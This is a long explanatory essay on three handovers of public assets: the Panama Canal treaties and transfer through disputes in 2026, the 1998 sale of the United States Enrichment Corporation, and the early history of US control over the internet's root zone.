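The second treaty, usually called the Neutrality Treaty, has no end date. It requires the canal to stay open in peace and war to ships of all nations on equal terms, with tolls that are "just, reasonable, equitable". Any country's warships may pass without inspection. After 1999 only Panama may operate the canal or maintain military forces on Panamanian territory. American and Panamanian warships have no right to pass free of charge, but they may pass "expeditiously", which the Senate's amendments define as going to the head of the line if necessary.

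### What the Senate added

Panamanians approved the treaties in a plebiscite on 23 October 1977, with about two-thirds in favour. The US Senate approved each treaty the following spring by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than it needed, and only after adding terms of its own.

One amendment incorporated a joint statement that the two governments had issued a few days before the plebiscite. Under it, each country would defend the canal against "any threat to the regime of neutrality", but the United States would have no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. A condition proposed by Senator Dennis DeConcini went further, allowing each country to act independently if the canal closes or anyone interferes with its operations. Each may take the steps it "deems necessary" to reopen the canal, including using military force in Panama. Panamanians were furious, and a month later the Senate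 softened the condition with a reservation. Under the reservation, any American action must aim only to keep the canal open, neutral, secure and accessible, and must not be interpreted as a right of intervention. Even so, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, attributed much of the political support for the treaties to his assurance that the United States would overthrow any Panamanian government that shut the canal.

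Panama's voters had not seen the DeConcini condition when they voted on the treaties, and Torrijos did not hold a second plebiscite. The ratification documents in *The Panama Canal Treaties of 1977* cite the original plebiscite as Panama's approval. The two governments accepted the same words but told their publics different things about them. When Carter and Torrijos completed the ratification in Panama on 16 June 1978, Panama added a declaration that it would reject any country's attempt to intervene in its affairs.

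The treaties also leave open who would settle a disagreement about those words. The Panama Canal Treaty provided for consultation and, if both sides agreed, arbitration for disputes, but it expired in 1999. The Neutrality Treaty names no court, arbitrator or committee, so each government judges for itself whether it may act.

The Senate also required the canal to pay the US Treasury interest on the American government's investment in it, and barred the treaties from taking effect before October 1979 unless Congress passed the necessary legislation by the end of that March. Congress missed the March deadline, and Carter signed the law setting up the canal's new operator four days before the treaties came into force.

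### Twenty years in stages

| Date | What passed to Panama |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1979 | Jurisdiction over the Canal Zone, the railway, the commercial ports, four of nine seats on the canal's board, and the post of deputy administrator |
| Spring 1982 | The remaining American police powers, courts and prisons in the former Zone |
| 1 January 1990 | The post of administrator |
| In parcels until 1999 | Housing, other land and military bases |
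| Noon, 31 December 1999 | The canal, its equipment and its revenue, and responsibility for running it |

On the first day of the transfer, the Canal Zone ceased to exist, and a new US government agency, the Panama Canal Commission, replaced the company that had run the canal. The company had also run much of daily life in the Zone. The treaty's annex lists activities the Commission could not take on, including bowling alleys, laundries, pastry shops and cinemas. Excluding these made the remaining job smaller and easier to hand over.

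The Commission's board had five American and four Panamanian members, a ratio that was fixed for the life of the treaty, according to Country Studies. Panama chose its candidates, but the United States appointed them and could remove them after consulting Panama. *Title 22* of the US Code reserved one of the nine seats for an officer of the Defense Department. A Panamanian administrator ran the canal from 1990 but reported to this American-majority board, so Panama had ten years of practice in the top job before it could set policy.

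The treaty was just as detailed about ordinary jobs. Panamanians had long done most of the canal's manual work, while Americans held most of the skilled and senior posts. The Commission had to prefer qualified Panamanian applicants, train more of them, and recruit abroad only for skills it could not find in Panama. Within five years, it had to employ at least 20 per cent fewer Americans from the old company than the company itself had employed. New foreign employees would normally stay no longer than five years. To stop experienced people from leaving all at once, the treaty protected existing workers' pay and conditions and promised early retirement on good terms.

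The canal's pilots show how far this had gone by the end of the transfer. Pilots take command of each ship during its passage, and they need years of experience before they can handle the largest ships. Nine months after the handover, 264 of the canal's 289 pilots were Panamanian, according to its new operator, the Panama Canal Authority (2000). Most of the Panamanian pilots must have qualified while the Commission was in charge.

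The United States returned land and bases in parcels over the twenty years, about 370,000 acres with some 7,000 buildings. The last large American bases closed in late 1999. The ratification documents allowed the two governments to agree to keep American forces in Panama after that year. They discussed an international anti-drug centre at one of the air bases, but the talks failed in 1998. The United States left unexploded shells on its old firing ranges, and Panama complained that it had not done enough to clear them.

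### How the timetable survived Noriega

The transfer nearly broke down halfway through. Manuel Noriega, who commanded Panama's armed forces, had controlled the country since 1983 while civilians served as president. In February 1988 American prosecutors charged him with drug trafficking, and the US government soon froze Panamanian government assets and withheld the canal payments. In May 1989 Noriega's government annulled an election that his opponents had won.

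The treaty required a Panamanian administrator from 1 January 1990. Noriega's government nominated one, but President George H. W. Bush refused to appoint him. On 20 December 1989 American troops invaded Panama and removed Noriega from power. The canal closed for about a day. On 1 January the Panamanian deputy administrator, Fernando Manfredo, became acting administrator. A permanent Panamanian administrator, Gilberto Guardia, took office that September.

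The Commission's design explains part of this. It was an American agency with its own income from tolls, so it could keep working while the two governments were barely speaking. Noriega could nominate people but not appoint them. Americans who feared him had little reason to abandon the treaty in 1989, because the United States would control the canal for another ten years.

The fixed end date also helped, because the United States did not have to approve the remaining steps again after the invasion, when many in Congress might have preferred to wait. Bush had named protecting the treaty among his reasons for invading, and the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion. If he had then kept the canal, he would have confirmed his critics' suspicions about his motives.

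Still, the transfer stayed on schedule partly because the United States, the stronger party, used force to remove a Panamanian government it distrusted. The new government remained friendly through the 1990s. Nobody knows whether the United States would have left on time if Noriega had still been in power in 1999. Panama would have had no comparable remedy if Washington had refused to leave.

### A canal its own government could not sell

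Panama used the 1990s to decide how to run the canal without the United States. In 1994 it added a section to its constitution that makes the canal a permanent possession of the nation, which no government can sell, mortgage or give away. A law of 11 June 1997 set up the Panama Canal Authority, an autonomous state agency, two and a half years before it had to run the canal. The authority took over most of the Commission's staff.

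The Panama Canal Authority's board has eleven members. The president of Panama chooses the chair, who is also the minister for canal affairs, and the legislature chooses one other member. The president appoints the remaining nine with the approval of the cabinet and the legislature. Directors serve for nine years, longer than any presidential term, and the law limits the grounds for removing them. The legislature can approve or reject the authority's budget, which is separate from the national one.

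These rules address a fear, shared by many Panamanians and American opponents of the transfer, that politicians would hand out jobs at the canal and drain its income. But the rules also mean that a new president inherits most of the board, so Panamanian voters who dislike how the canal is run can change its direction only slowly.

### Could Panama run it?

In the 1970s, American opponents of the treaties often argued that Panama lacked the skills and political stability to operate the canal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Canal Zone* (1977), published shortly before the signing, summarized the arguments for and against transfer and discussed the canal's economic and military importance separately. A badly run canal would have been an economic and military problem for the United States too.

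Five years after the handover, the Panama Canal Authority's *ACP Assumed Control of Waterway December 31, 1999* (2004) compared fiscal 2004 with fiscal 1999, the last full fiscal year (October to September) under the Commission. Accidents had fallen from 28 to 10, the fewest in 81 years. The average time a ship took to wait its turn and pass through had fallen from 32.9 hours to 26.7, even as tonnage rose 17 per cent and transits by the largest ships that could fit rose 27 per cent.

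The authority counted all of this itself and published the figures to celebrate an anniversary. Its accident counts are also hard to reconcile. In October 2000 it reported 16 accidents for January to September of that year, against 19 in the same months of 1999 and 18 in 1998. The 1999 count is consistent with the figure of 28 for fiscal 1999 if nine accidents happened in the last three months of 1998. But the canal reported 34 accidents for fiscal 2001 and 2002 combined, 40 per cent fewer than in the previous two years. The earlier total must then have been about 57, which leaves about 29 for fiscal 2000. Only 16 of those happened after December 1999, so about 13 must have happened in the last three months of American control. Either that quarter was unusually bad or the authority did not always count accidents the same way.

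The early claim of a safety record was weak, because a drop from 19 accidents to 16 in more than nine thousand transits could easily be chance. The later drop from 28 to 10 is too large to be chance. A change in how accidents were counted might explain some of it, but only a drastic change could make a canal that was getting worse appear to have a third as many accidents.

Credit for the improvement is harder to assign. In 2000 the authority was already far into a $1 billion modernization programme, mainly to widen the Gaillard Cut, a narrow channel through the hills where large ships could not pass each other. The Commission had started the widening in the early 1990s. Waiting and transit times fell most around the time the work finished, averaging 26.2 hours in fiscal 2001 and 2002. The authority finished the Commission's project with largely the same workforce, as a phased transfer should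 allow. The comparison gives little idea of how Panama would have coped if it had taken over suddenly in 1979.

The canal's expansion was a better test of Panama's own judgement. The constitution required a referendum on any new set of locks, and on 22 October 2006 more than three-quarters of those who voted approved the plan, although turnout was below half. The new locks opened in June 2016, nearly two years late and after bitter disputes with the contractors. By fiscal 2026 they carried 52.2 per cent of the canal's tonnage, according to Día Día's *Canal de Panamá ingresó 6.600 millones de dólares* (2026).

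Water shortages have been the authority's most serious problem. Every passage uses fresh water from lakes that also supply Panama's largest cities. During the drought of 2023 and 2024, the authority cut daily transits from the usual 36 to as few as 22. Low rainfall returned in 2026, and the authority set much milder limits of 32 and then 33 ships a day. It wants to build a reservoir on the Indio River, which would force villagers there to move. An American operator would have faced the same droughts, but no one can know whether it would have planned for them earlier.

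The prediction that Panama could not run the canal was wrong. The canal handled 13,951 transits in fiscal 2026, 4.1 per cent more than the year before, and no major operating or maintenance failure has interrupted traffic for long in the 27 years since the handover. The canal authority may well have overstated its performance, but shipping companies pay for each transit and would have noticed if the canal had stopped working properly.

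### From break-even tolls to profit

Users felt the change in price most. The United States had run the canal to cover its costs. The authority says it turned the canal from a "profit-neutral utility" into a market-oriented business.

Under the 1977 treaty, Panama received 30 US cents, adjusted for inflation, for each ton of shipping capacity that passed through the canal. Country Studies reports that Panama's negotiators could expect this to bring in $40 million to $70 million a year. Panama also received a fixed $10 million a year, plus another $10 million for police, fire and street services. A further payment of up to $10 million a year depended on a surplus, but the Senate made this payment easy to avoid. It specified that the Commission did not have to set tolls high enough to produce a surplus, and that most of any unpaid balance would be cancelled in 1999. Even so, Panama received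 far more than the $2.3 million a year it had been getting shortly before the treaty.

After 1999 the payments grew far faster than traffic. They came to $1,332.3 million over the first five years, or about $266 million a year. For fiscal 2025 the authority paid $2.965 billion, made up of $591 million in tonnage fees, $2.372 billion in surplus and a small remainder for public services (gCaptain 2025). On that year's 489.2 million tons, the tonnage fee works out at about $1.21 a ton, up from the treaty's 30 cents. The surplus payment rose much more, from at most $10 million a year to more than two hundred times that amount.

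Maritime Logistics Professional's *Panama Canal Commemorates 26 Years of National Administration* (2026) gives the authority's own total for those years as $31.231 billion. Panama received less than 5 per cent of this in the first five years, and much of it after the canal was expanded. La Prensa's *Ingresos del Canal de Panamá se duplicaron en 10 años* (June 2026) reported that revenue had doubled since the new locks opened, while payments to the state had risen by 215 per cent.

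Shipowners pay for this and pass on what they can to exporters and consumers. In 1999 the toll was $2.57 a ton for a loaded ship and less for an empty one, so tolls on that year's 227.5 million tons brought in at most about $585 million. In fiscal 2025 the canal's total revenue was $5.705 billion, or $11.66 a ton. That includes charges for other services, such as reserving a place in the queue, but neither those charges nor a rough doubling of American prices would account for the whole increase. In fiscal 2026 revenue rose by about 16 per cent, to $6.6 billion, while tonnage rose by 6.5 per cent, so revenue per ton increased again.

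Much of this is profit. The Panama Canal Authority's *Panama Canal Maintains Operational and Financial Strength* reports a preliminary, unaudited net profit of $4.134 billion for fiscal 2025, about 72 per cent of revenue. The annual report (Panama Canal Authority, 2026) gives a larger figure, $4.241 billion in "direct and indirect contributions" to the economy, but this depends on what counts as indirect. The Authority expects revenue to fall to $5.555 billion in fiscal 2027 because of drought, but has budgeted $3.608 billion for the treasury.

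Whether this is fair depends on whom one thinks the canal was meant to serve. Under break-even tolls, most of the value of Panama's geography went to shippers in rich countries and very little went to Panama. Panama now charges closer to what the shortcut is worth. But ships that would otherwise sail around South America have few alternatives, and a 72 per cent profit margin is a sign of monopoly. The Neutrality Treaty requires reasonable tolls but does not specify who decides what is reasonable. The canal's main customers, the United States, China and Japan, have no vote on its board.

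### The American demand to take it back

In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, complained that Panama was overcharging American ships and letting China gain control of the canal, and demanded that Panama return it. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, rejected each point. The following month Trump said in his inaugural address that China was operating the canal and that the United States was taking it back. A Republican congressman, Dusty Johnson, announced a bill to authorise negotiations to reacquire the canal. In February 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned Mulino that without immediate changes the United States would act to protect its rights under the Neutrality Treaty.

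Rubio's warning had some basis in the text. The 1977 joint statement covers "any threat" to neutrality, not only closure of the canal, and the treaty defines the canal to include its entrances. A company linked to China ran a port at each entrance. In a war, whoever controlled those ports might be able to obstruct ships or gather information about them.

The objections are stronger, though. The DeConcini condition applies only when the canal has closed or somebody has interfered with its operations, and nobody showed that either had happened. High tolls do not violate neutrality if every country's ships pay them on the same terms. Above all, the United States retained a right to keep the canal open, not to own it, operate it or collect its tolls, and the treaty states that only Panama shall operate it. Even a lawful intervention would therefore give the United States no right to keep the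 canal.

The demands produced concessions. In April 2025 Panama agreed to let American troops rotate through Panamanian facilities for training and exercises. Critics in Panama called this a breach of the rule against foreign forces, but the two governments could point to a clause in the 1978 ratification documents that allows them to agree on stationing American forces. Washington also wanted its warships to use the canal without paying, a right the treaty had never included. The State Department announced in February 2025 that Panama had agreed to this, but the canal authority denied it.

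In December 2026 the Panama Canal Authority was still running the canal, and the United States had not taken it back. No tribunal had ruled on the American interpretation of the treaty, because the treaty does not provide for one.

### The ports are a separate matter

Much of the argument about Chinese control concerned Balboa and Cristóbal, the container ports at the Pacific and Atlantic ends of the canal. Neither port operates the locks, assigns pilots or decides which ships go first. The 1977 treaty separates running the canal from running the ports. Its annex lists vessel movement, locks, tugs and water levels as part of running the canal, and lists "commercial pier and dock services" among the activities the Commission had to give up in 1979.

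Panama was therefore free to lease the ports to a private company before it took over the canal. From 1997 the Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, ran both ports, one at each end of the canal. For almost three years of that time, an American agency still ran the canal itself.

Panama renewed the lease for 25 years in 2021. In 2025 CK Hutchison announced a preliminary deal to sell its worldwide ports business, including the two Panamanian ports, for $23 billion to a group that included the American investment firm BlackRock. The sale made little progress amid legal challenges and tension between China and the United States, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong conglomerate seeks $1.5 billion in damages from Panama* (2026).

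In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court struck down the contract under which CK Hutchison ran the ports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CK Hutchison seeks over $1.5 billion from Panama over port*. The government seized both ports in February. The ruling gave Washington much of what it wanted, a year after Trump's threats. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the judges were responding to American pressure. Panama's comptroller had challenged the contract before the court, and the judges may have had sound constitutional grounds for striking it down.

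CK Hutchison calls the seizure part of a "state attack campaign" against its assets. According to La Estrella de Panamá's *CK Hutchison comienza arbitraje contra Panamá y reclama más de $1,500 millones* (2026), CK Hutchison notified Panama of a dispute under an investment protection treaty on 4 February. In March the Panama Ports Company sought at least $2 billion for breach of its contract. In April it began a case against the Danish shipping group Maersk, which had taken over some of its port operations and denies liability. In August CK Hutchison itself claimed more than $1.5 billion from Panama under the treaty.

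Both claims against Panama arise from the loss of the same two ports, so their $3.5 billion total probably overstates what Panama could owe, although the company says its treaty rights are distinct from its subsidiary's contract rights. Even the full $3.5 billion is not much more than the canal paid the treasury for fiscal 2025. In November, La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026) reported that Panama was hiring an international law firm for $3.8 million to defend the treaty case.

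The seizure raised the question of whether the canal authority should run the ports itself. In September, Newsroom Panama's *The Administration of the Ports of Balboa and Cristóbal is Ruled Out* (2026) reported that it would not, and the minister for canal affairs, José Ramón Icaza, said the authority had received no such proposal. La Estrella de Panamá's *El Canal proyecta dos nuevos puertos y descarta, por ahora, asumir otros* (2026) reported that in early December the authority still ruled out taking over existing concessions "for now".

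The canal authority is entering the port business another way, however. It plans two new container terminals, at Corozal and Telfers, costing about $2.6 billion, and expected to name the companies qualified to bid by the end of 2026. MarineLink's *Panama Canal to Name Terminal Bidders as Expansion Plans Advance* (2026) reports that the authority could award the concessions around the middle of 2027 and the terminals could open in 2030 or 2031. Maersk and the shipping line MSC may bid. If they won, they would be both customers and tenants of the agency that sets the canal's tolls, and would compete with shipping lines that are only customers. The Neutrality Treaty's promise of equal terms would apply to their ships in the canal, but Panama would have to decide what equal treatment means at the terminals.

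## The sale of United States uranium enrichment in 1998

In July 1998, the United States government sold its whole uranium enrichment business to private shareholders. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. The same process can raise the share above 90 per cent to make material for bombs, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel has much of the equipment and skill it needs to make a weapon.

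The business ran two plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, which the Atomic Energy Commission had built in the 1950s for the weapons programme. In the 1960s the plants switched to making fuel for power stations. They used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of filters and uses a lot of electricity. European competitors used centrifuges, which spin the gas and use far less electricity.

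The Energy Policy Act of 1992 created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that took over uranium enrichment from the Energy Department in 1993 and had to prepare for its own sale. A 1996 law (*42 USC 2297h1*) authorised the sale and required it to provide for USEC's long-term viability, the continued operation of the plants, and a reliable domestic source of uranium mining, conversion and enrichment. The government could seek the highest price only as far as these aims allowed.

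The shares sold for $14.25 each. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the proceeds at nearly $1.9 billion, including $500 million that USEC borrowed and paid to the government. The Treasury also kept about $1.2 billion of USEC's cash. In return, investors got a company with 73 million pounds of government uranium, two plants leased at a nominal rent, and electricity for less than 2 cents a kilowatt-hour. The government kept nearly all the liability for past contamination.

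### Who decided, and on whose advice

The law left the decision to USEC's five presidentially appointed board members, subject to the Treasury secretary's approval. Gary Gensler, who supervised the sale for the Treasury, defended it at a hearing in April 2000 (House Committee on Commerce, *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, 2000). The main alternative to a share sale was a $1.9 billion buyout led by the Carlyle Group, an investment firm. Carlyle's plan involved $1.2 billion of debt and a net loss of about 1,400 jobs within two years, compared with $500 million and about 500 jobs for the share sale. The board unanimously chose the share sale on 11 June 1998, then approved the price in July by three votes to one, with one abstention.

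Investment banks, including Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, advised on the sale, and the Treasury consulted many agencies. Some of the agencies' reviews were thin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to consider whether domestic supply would remain reliable, treated an investment-grade credit rating as sufficient evidence. The Commerce Department warned that any thorough analysis would require "great speculation" about future markets. Ted Strickland, the congressman for the Portsmouth plant's district, read out part of a board transcript in which the chairman turned down a member's request for a national security briefing, citing Gensler's assurance that senior officials had already studied the matter. Gensler replied that he had not known of the request.

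### A security task that competed with the company's own product

The member wanted a briefing because USEC, besides making fuel, was the sole American agent for buying highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, a role it kept after the sale. In February 1993 the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of this uranium over twenty years for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute it to reactor grade before shipping it. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment and resold the fuel to power companies.

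Every Russian delivery replaced enriched uranium that USEC could have made itself. By 2000 Russian material made up over half of USEC's annual sales, and its own plants were running at 25 to 35 per cent of capacity, which raised the cost of each unit they produced.

By a rough calculation, USEC could earn more by enriching uranium itself than by buying enrichment from Russia, as long as it had cheap power to spare. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units. Ernest Moniz, an Energy Department under secretary, told the committee that each extra cent per kilowatt-hour added $25 to the cost of a unit, so at USEC's average rate the electricity for a unit cost less than $50. By GAO's figures, the company had paid Russia an average of about $85 per unit. Other running costs would narrow the gap. Falkenrath (1996) identified USEC's conflict of interest two years before the sale.

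### Stiglitz's objection and the replies

The best-known opponent inside the government was Joseph Stiglitz, an economist who served on the president's Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997 and chaired it for the last two years. He told the committee that the sale had serious risks and "virtually no upside gains". He said a private USEC would find ways to slow the flow of Russian uranium, and he doubted any regulator could stop it.

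Stiglitz's main evidence was that USEC had already declined a Russian offer to sell substantially more uranium and had made a payment that he could interpret only as "hush money". USEC's representatives then assured officials that they would never slow the flow of Russian uranium, unaware that some of those present knew about the secret agreement. In *Former CEA Chairman Joseph Stiglitz*, he recalls that the discovery temporarily halted the privatization.

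USEC was still government property when it refused the offer, so the conflict began when Congress told a public corporation to run like a business, some years before it had any shareholders. But until the sale, the president could replace USEC's board or take the task away from it, while afterward he would have to negotiate with the company.

Stiglitz also thought the financial case was weak. USEC had already made most of the possible efficiency gains as a public corporation. Selling it would bring in money once, but the government would give up USEC's future income. Much of the $1.9 billion was payment for uranium, which anyone could have sold.

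Supporters of the sale gave several answers. William Timbers, USEC's chief executive before and after it, said that the government's enrichment business had been failing and that six administrations had worked to privatize it. Gensler stressed that national security officials had approved the plan and that a new interagency committee would oversee the warhead purchases. In the Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, USEC argued that its interests matched the government's, because only it had the customers, stocks and money to handle so much Russian fuel.

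Moniz's reply was the most persuasive. He argued that USEC could have resigned as agent at the end of 1999 but chose to stay, which suggested that the role was worth having. An unvalidated estimate prepared for the Energy Department put the cost of replacing all the Russian material with domestic production at twice USEC's own figure, and Moniz pointed out that not all of USEC's electricity was cheap. He and Stiglitz could both be right, because USEC had good reason to keep a competitor from becoming the agent and also to want less Russian uranium at a lower price.

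### What happened after the sale

The first rescue came within three months. In October 1998 Congress provided $325 million to buy natural uranium from Russia. Russia had been halting deliveries because it could not sell this part of its material. USEC had originally agreed to pay for the natural uranium, but the 1996 privatization law gave it back to Russia and limited how much Russia could sell in the United States. Prices were also falling, partly because USEC was selling its own stockpile. USEC's income from natural uranium rose from $25.9 million in fiscal 1997 to $101.6 million in fiscal 2000.

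In June 1999 USEC abandoned the laser enrichment process meant to replace its old plants, after the government had spent more than $1.7 billion on it. That autumn USEC considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. Timbers later told Congress that Russian fuel cost more than USEC could sell it for. GAO found that this was not yet true on average, because most customers were still paying higher prices under old contracts, so the $200 million would have compensated shareholders for profits they had expected but not received. The Energy Department refused to pay, and USEC stayed on as agent.

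The government had been poorly prepared to challenge USEC's claims. The oversight committee was supposed to have procedures for replacing USEC but had none, and it kept no minutes that GAO could examine. An Energy Department official complained that USEC had not supplied enough data to test its claims. USEC replied that it had provided everything officials asked for.

The protection for the plants failed next. USEC had promised the Treasury to keep both open until 2005 unless a "significant event" occurred, such as the loss of its investment-grade credit rating. It lost that rating in February 2000. Richard Miller, a policy analyst for the plants' union, accused the company of borrowing to buy back shares to cause the downgrade. He did not prove it, but the clause released USEC from an expensive promise when its finances worsened, and management had some control over those finances. In June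 the company announced that Portsmouth would stop enriching uranium the following year. The Energy Department then planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep the plant on standby for five years.

The downgrade also led the NRC to review USEC's operating certificate, which by law the NRC could not issue if doing so would harm reliable domestic supply. The NRC took no action, reasoning that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm supply. Like the threatened revocation of Intelsat's licences, withdrawal would have hurt the customers it was meant to protect.

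USEC also wanted to pay Russia less. Its fixed-price contract ran until the end of 2001, and it proposed a discount from market prices. In a speech quoted by Government Executive (2001), Russia's atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, objected that the agreement should not compensate USEC for its own inefficiency. The two governments approved market-linked terms in 2002. Meanwhile, USEC had filed a trade complaint against its two European competitors. Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the purchases of warhead uranium, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that if the complaint succeeded, USEC would have a monopoly over American nuclear fuel.

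Stiglitz's worst fear did not come true. The Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026) records that the purchases ended in 2013 after removing all 500 tonnes. Of the five interruptions before late 2000, three arose from the unsold natural uranium, one from a lawsuit against Russia, one from defective shipping cylinders, and none from USEC refusing a delivery.

The company did much worse. Paducah, its last diffusion plant, closed in 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. Before the bankruptcy, the Energy Department had tried to help, for instance by giving leftover uranium to a third party for USEC to enrich again. GAO thought the department probably lacked the authority to do this. In a separate review, GAO found that other uranium deals with USEC broke federal fiscal law because the department had not deposited the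 net proceeds in the Treasury.

### American enrichment in 2026

At the time of the sale, USEC supplied about three-quarters of the North American market. In 2025, domestic plants provided only 23 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought, and Russia provided 26 per cent, according to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026). A complete ban on Russian imports begins in January 2028.

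The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States is in New Mexico and belongs to Urenco, a European company. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) says the British government owns a third of Urenco, the Netherlands a third, and two German utilities the remaining third. The plant can meet about a third of American demand, and Urenco's chief executive says the company built it without public funding. The laws behind the 1998 sale required protection against foreign control of USEC. They kept the company out of foreign control, but could not keep the industry American-owned after USEC failed.

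The US government is now paying to rebuild American-owned enrichment capacity. Centrus has run a small group of centrifuges in Ohio under an Energy Department contract since 2023. In June 2026 the department chose it for a $900 million order to expand the site, with options worth up to $170 million more, as World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026) reports. The first new capacity should open in 2029, a year after the ban on Russian uranium imports takes full effect.

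The government has continued to control enrichment through licences. On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment, which is owned by an Australian and a Canadian company, to build and run a laser enrichment plant at Paducah. The plant could supply almost half of current American demand from about 2030. General Matter applied in September to build at Paducah too. Licensing lets the regulator stop an unsafe plant or an unacceptable owner, but not make anyone build. When Global Laser Enrichment received its licence, it had not yet made a final decision to invest.

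### How much the sale was to blame

The plants would probably have closed under any owner. They were nearly fifty years old, and electricity made up more than half of their production costs. According to Timbers, world enrichment prices fell by 15 per cent in the 22 months after the sale. The warhead agreement would have displaced half of USEC's output even if the government had kept the company, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 reduced demand again. Public ownership had not produced good technical choices either. The Energy Department gave up its own centrifuge programme in 1985 to pursue the laser process that USEC later abandoned.

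The sale is easier to blame for the lack of a replacement. The government took $1.7 billion out of USEC by keeping the company's cash and making it borrow, while the union estimated that a new enrichment plant would cost a little over $1 billion. The 1996 law ranked long-term viability above proceeds, but officials could count the proceeds immediately and could only forecast viability. The board also accepted management's confidence in the laser process without an independent review, although both rival bidders doubted the process would work. Once private, USEC spent money on dividends and share buybacks while it had no settled plan for a new plant.

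If the government had kept USEC, it might have spent the $1.7 billion on something else, so the $900 million order of 2026 cannot be blamed entirely on the sale. The sale's effect on the warhead purchases is clearer. The United States still got the uranium, but for fifteen years it relied on a company that could resign at thirty days' notice, subject to winding up its existing purchases, and whose directors' first duty was to shareholders.

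## Internet naming: why a two-year privatization took eighteen years

In June 1998, a month before it sold its uranium enrichment business, the United States government announced that it would hand control of the internet's central records of names and numbers to a new non-profit body. It expected to end its role by 30 September 2000 but did not do so until 1 October 2016.

### The root zone and the power to change it

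The domain name system translates names into the numbers that computers on the internet use to find one another. When somebody looks up www.senate.gov, their computer can query a root server to find the .gov server, then query that server about senate.gov and get the address from there. Guerrero (2002) described this system to senators on behalf of GAO in *Internet Management* and listed thirteen root servers. Each holds a copy of the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain (such as .gov, .com or .jp) and the servers that hold its records. If a top-level domain is missing from this file, almost nobody online can reach the names under it.

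Someone must also keep central records of the blocks of numerical addresses that regional registries hand out and of the protocol numbers that let programs recognise each other's messages. This work and the processing of changes to the root zone are together called the *IANA functions*, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

Most changes to the root zone are routine, such as a new server address for a country's domain. But whoever approves them also decides whether a new domain can open, and could in theory delete a country's domain and make the websites under it unreachable by name. Froomkin (2000), in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, wrote that control of the root gives "singular power in cyberspace". For most of the period before 2016, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, submitted each request for a change. The National Telecommunications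 and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and then Verisign, a company, edited the root zone file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA never refused a request. Other governments still objected, because only the US government could refuse one.

The power was limited in practice because the server operators might have declined to copy the new file if Washington had deleted a country's domain. Twelve organisations, including universities, companies and three American government agencies, ran the thirteen servers, and most did so voluntarily.

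### Postel and the fight over who could reassign the root

In 1972 Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles, suggested that the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, needed a "numbering czar". He took the job himself and did it until his death in 1998, according to *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary* by Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky. For most of that time he worked at the University of Southern California under Defense Department contracts. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) was a name for this work, not an organisation. In 1994 Postel wrote that the manager of a top-level domain was its "trustee", and that concerns about owning domains were inappropriate.

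This informal arrangement came under strain when domain names became valuable. Network Solutions, a Virginia company that Verisign later bought, registered names in .com, .net and .org under a government contract, and from 1995 it could charge $50 a year for each. Users complained about the monopoly. In 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 competing registries with 150 new top-level domains. A committee that IANA helped to organise, and in which two United Nations agencies took part, cut the number of new domains to seven. Competing companies would sell names in them under the supervision of a body in Switzerland. In the Los Angeles Times' *Net’s Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, Postel said that 88 sellers had signed up by February 1998.

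The plan could not start until somebody added the seven domains to the root file. Postel's supporters believed that IANA decided what went into that file, but Network Solutions ran the master server from which the other root servers copied it. American officials disliked the plan. The Department of Commerce (1999) later told Congress that the plan relied too heavily on intergovernmental bodies and lacked commercial support. On 1 July 1997 President Bill Clinton directed the department to privatize the system, and the committee's plan stalled.

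On 28 January 1998, two days before the government released its first proposal, Postel emailed the operators of the non-government root servers and asked them to copy the file from his machine instead of from Network Solutions. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) says that he wrote to eight of the twelve organisations and that they complied, while Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers had switched. The contents of the file stayed the same, so users noticed nothing. Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, called Postel, and on 3 February Postel asked the operators to switch back.

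People who followed these events still disagree about Postel's motives. He called it a test, but his original message mentions neither a test nor any return to the old arrangement, as Simon (2002) points out in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*. The message describes a "small step" towards a root that IANA would edit and publish itself. Magaziner told Simon that Postel had suggested the word "test" during their call to save face. Yet in *Requiem for Jon Postel*, an acquaintance who had been urging Postel to take control of the root recalls him ringing one day to say, "OK, let's test it." John Gilmore, who backed the Swiss plan, thinks Postel feared that Network Solutions would refuse to add its new competitors; his recollections appear in *Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025). Carpenter, who chaired the internet's main technical board at the time, insists that Postel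 was not a man for power plays.

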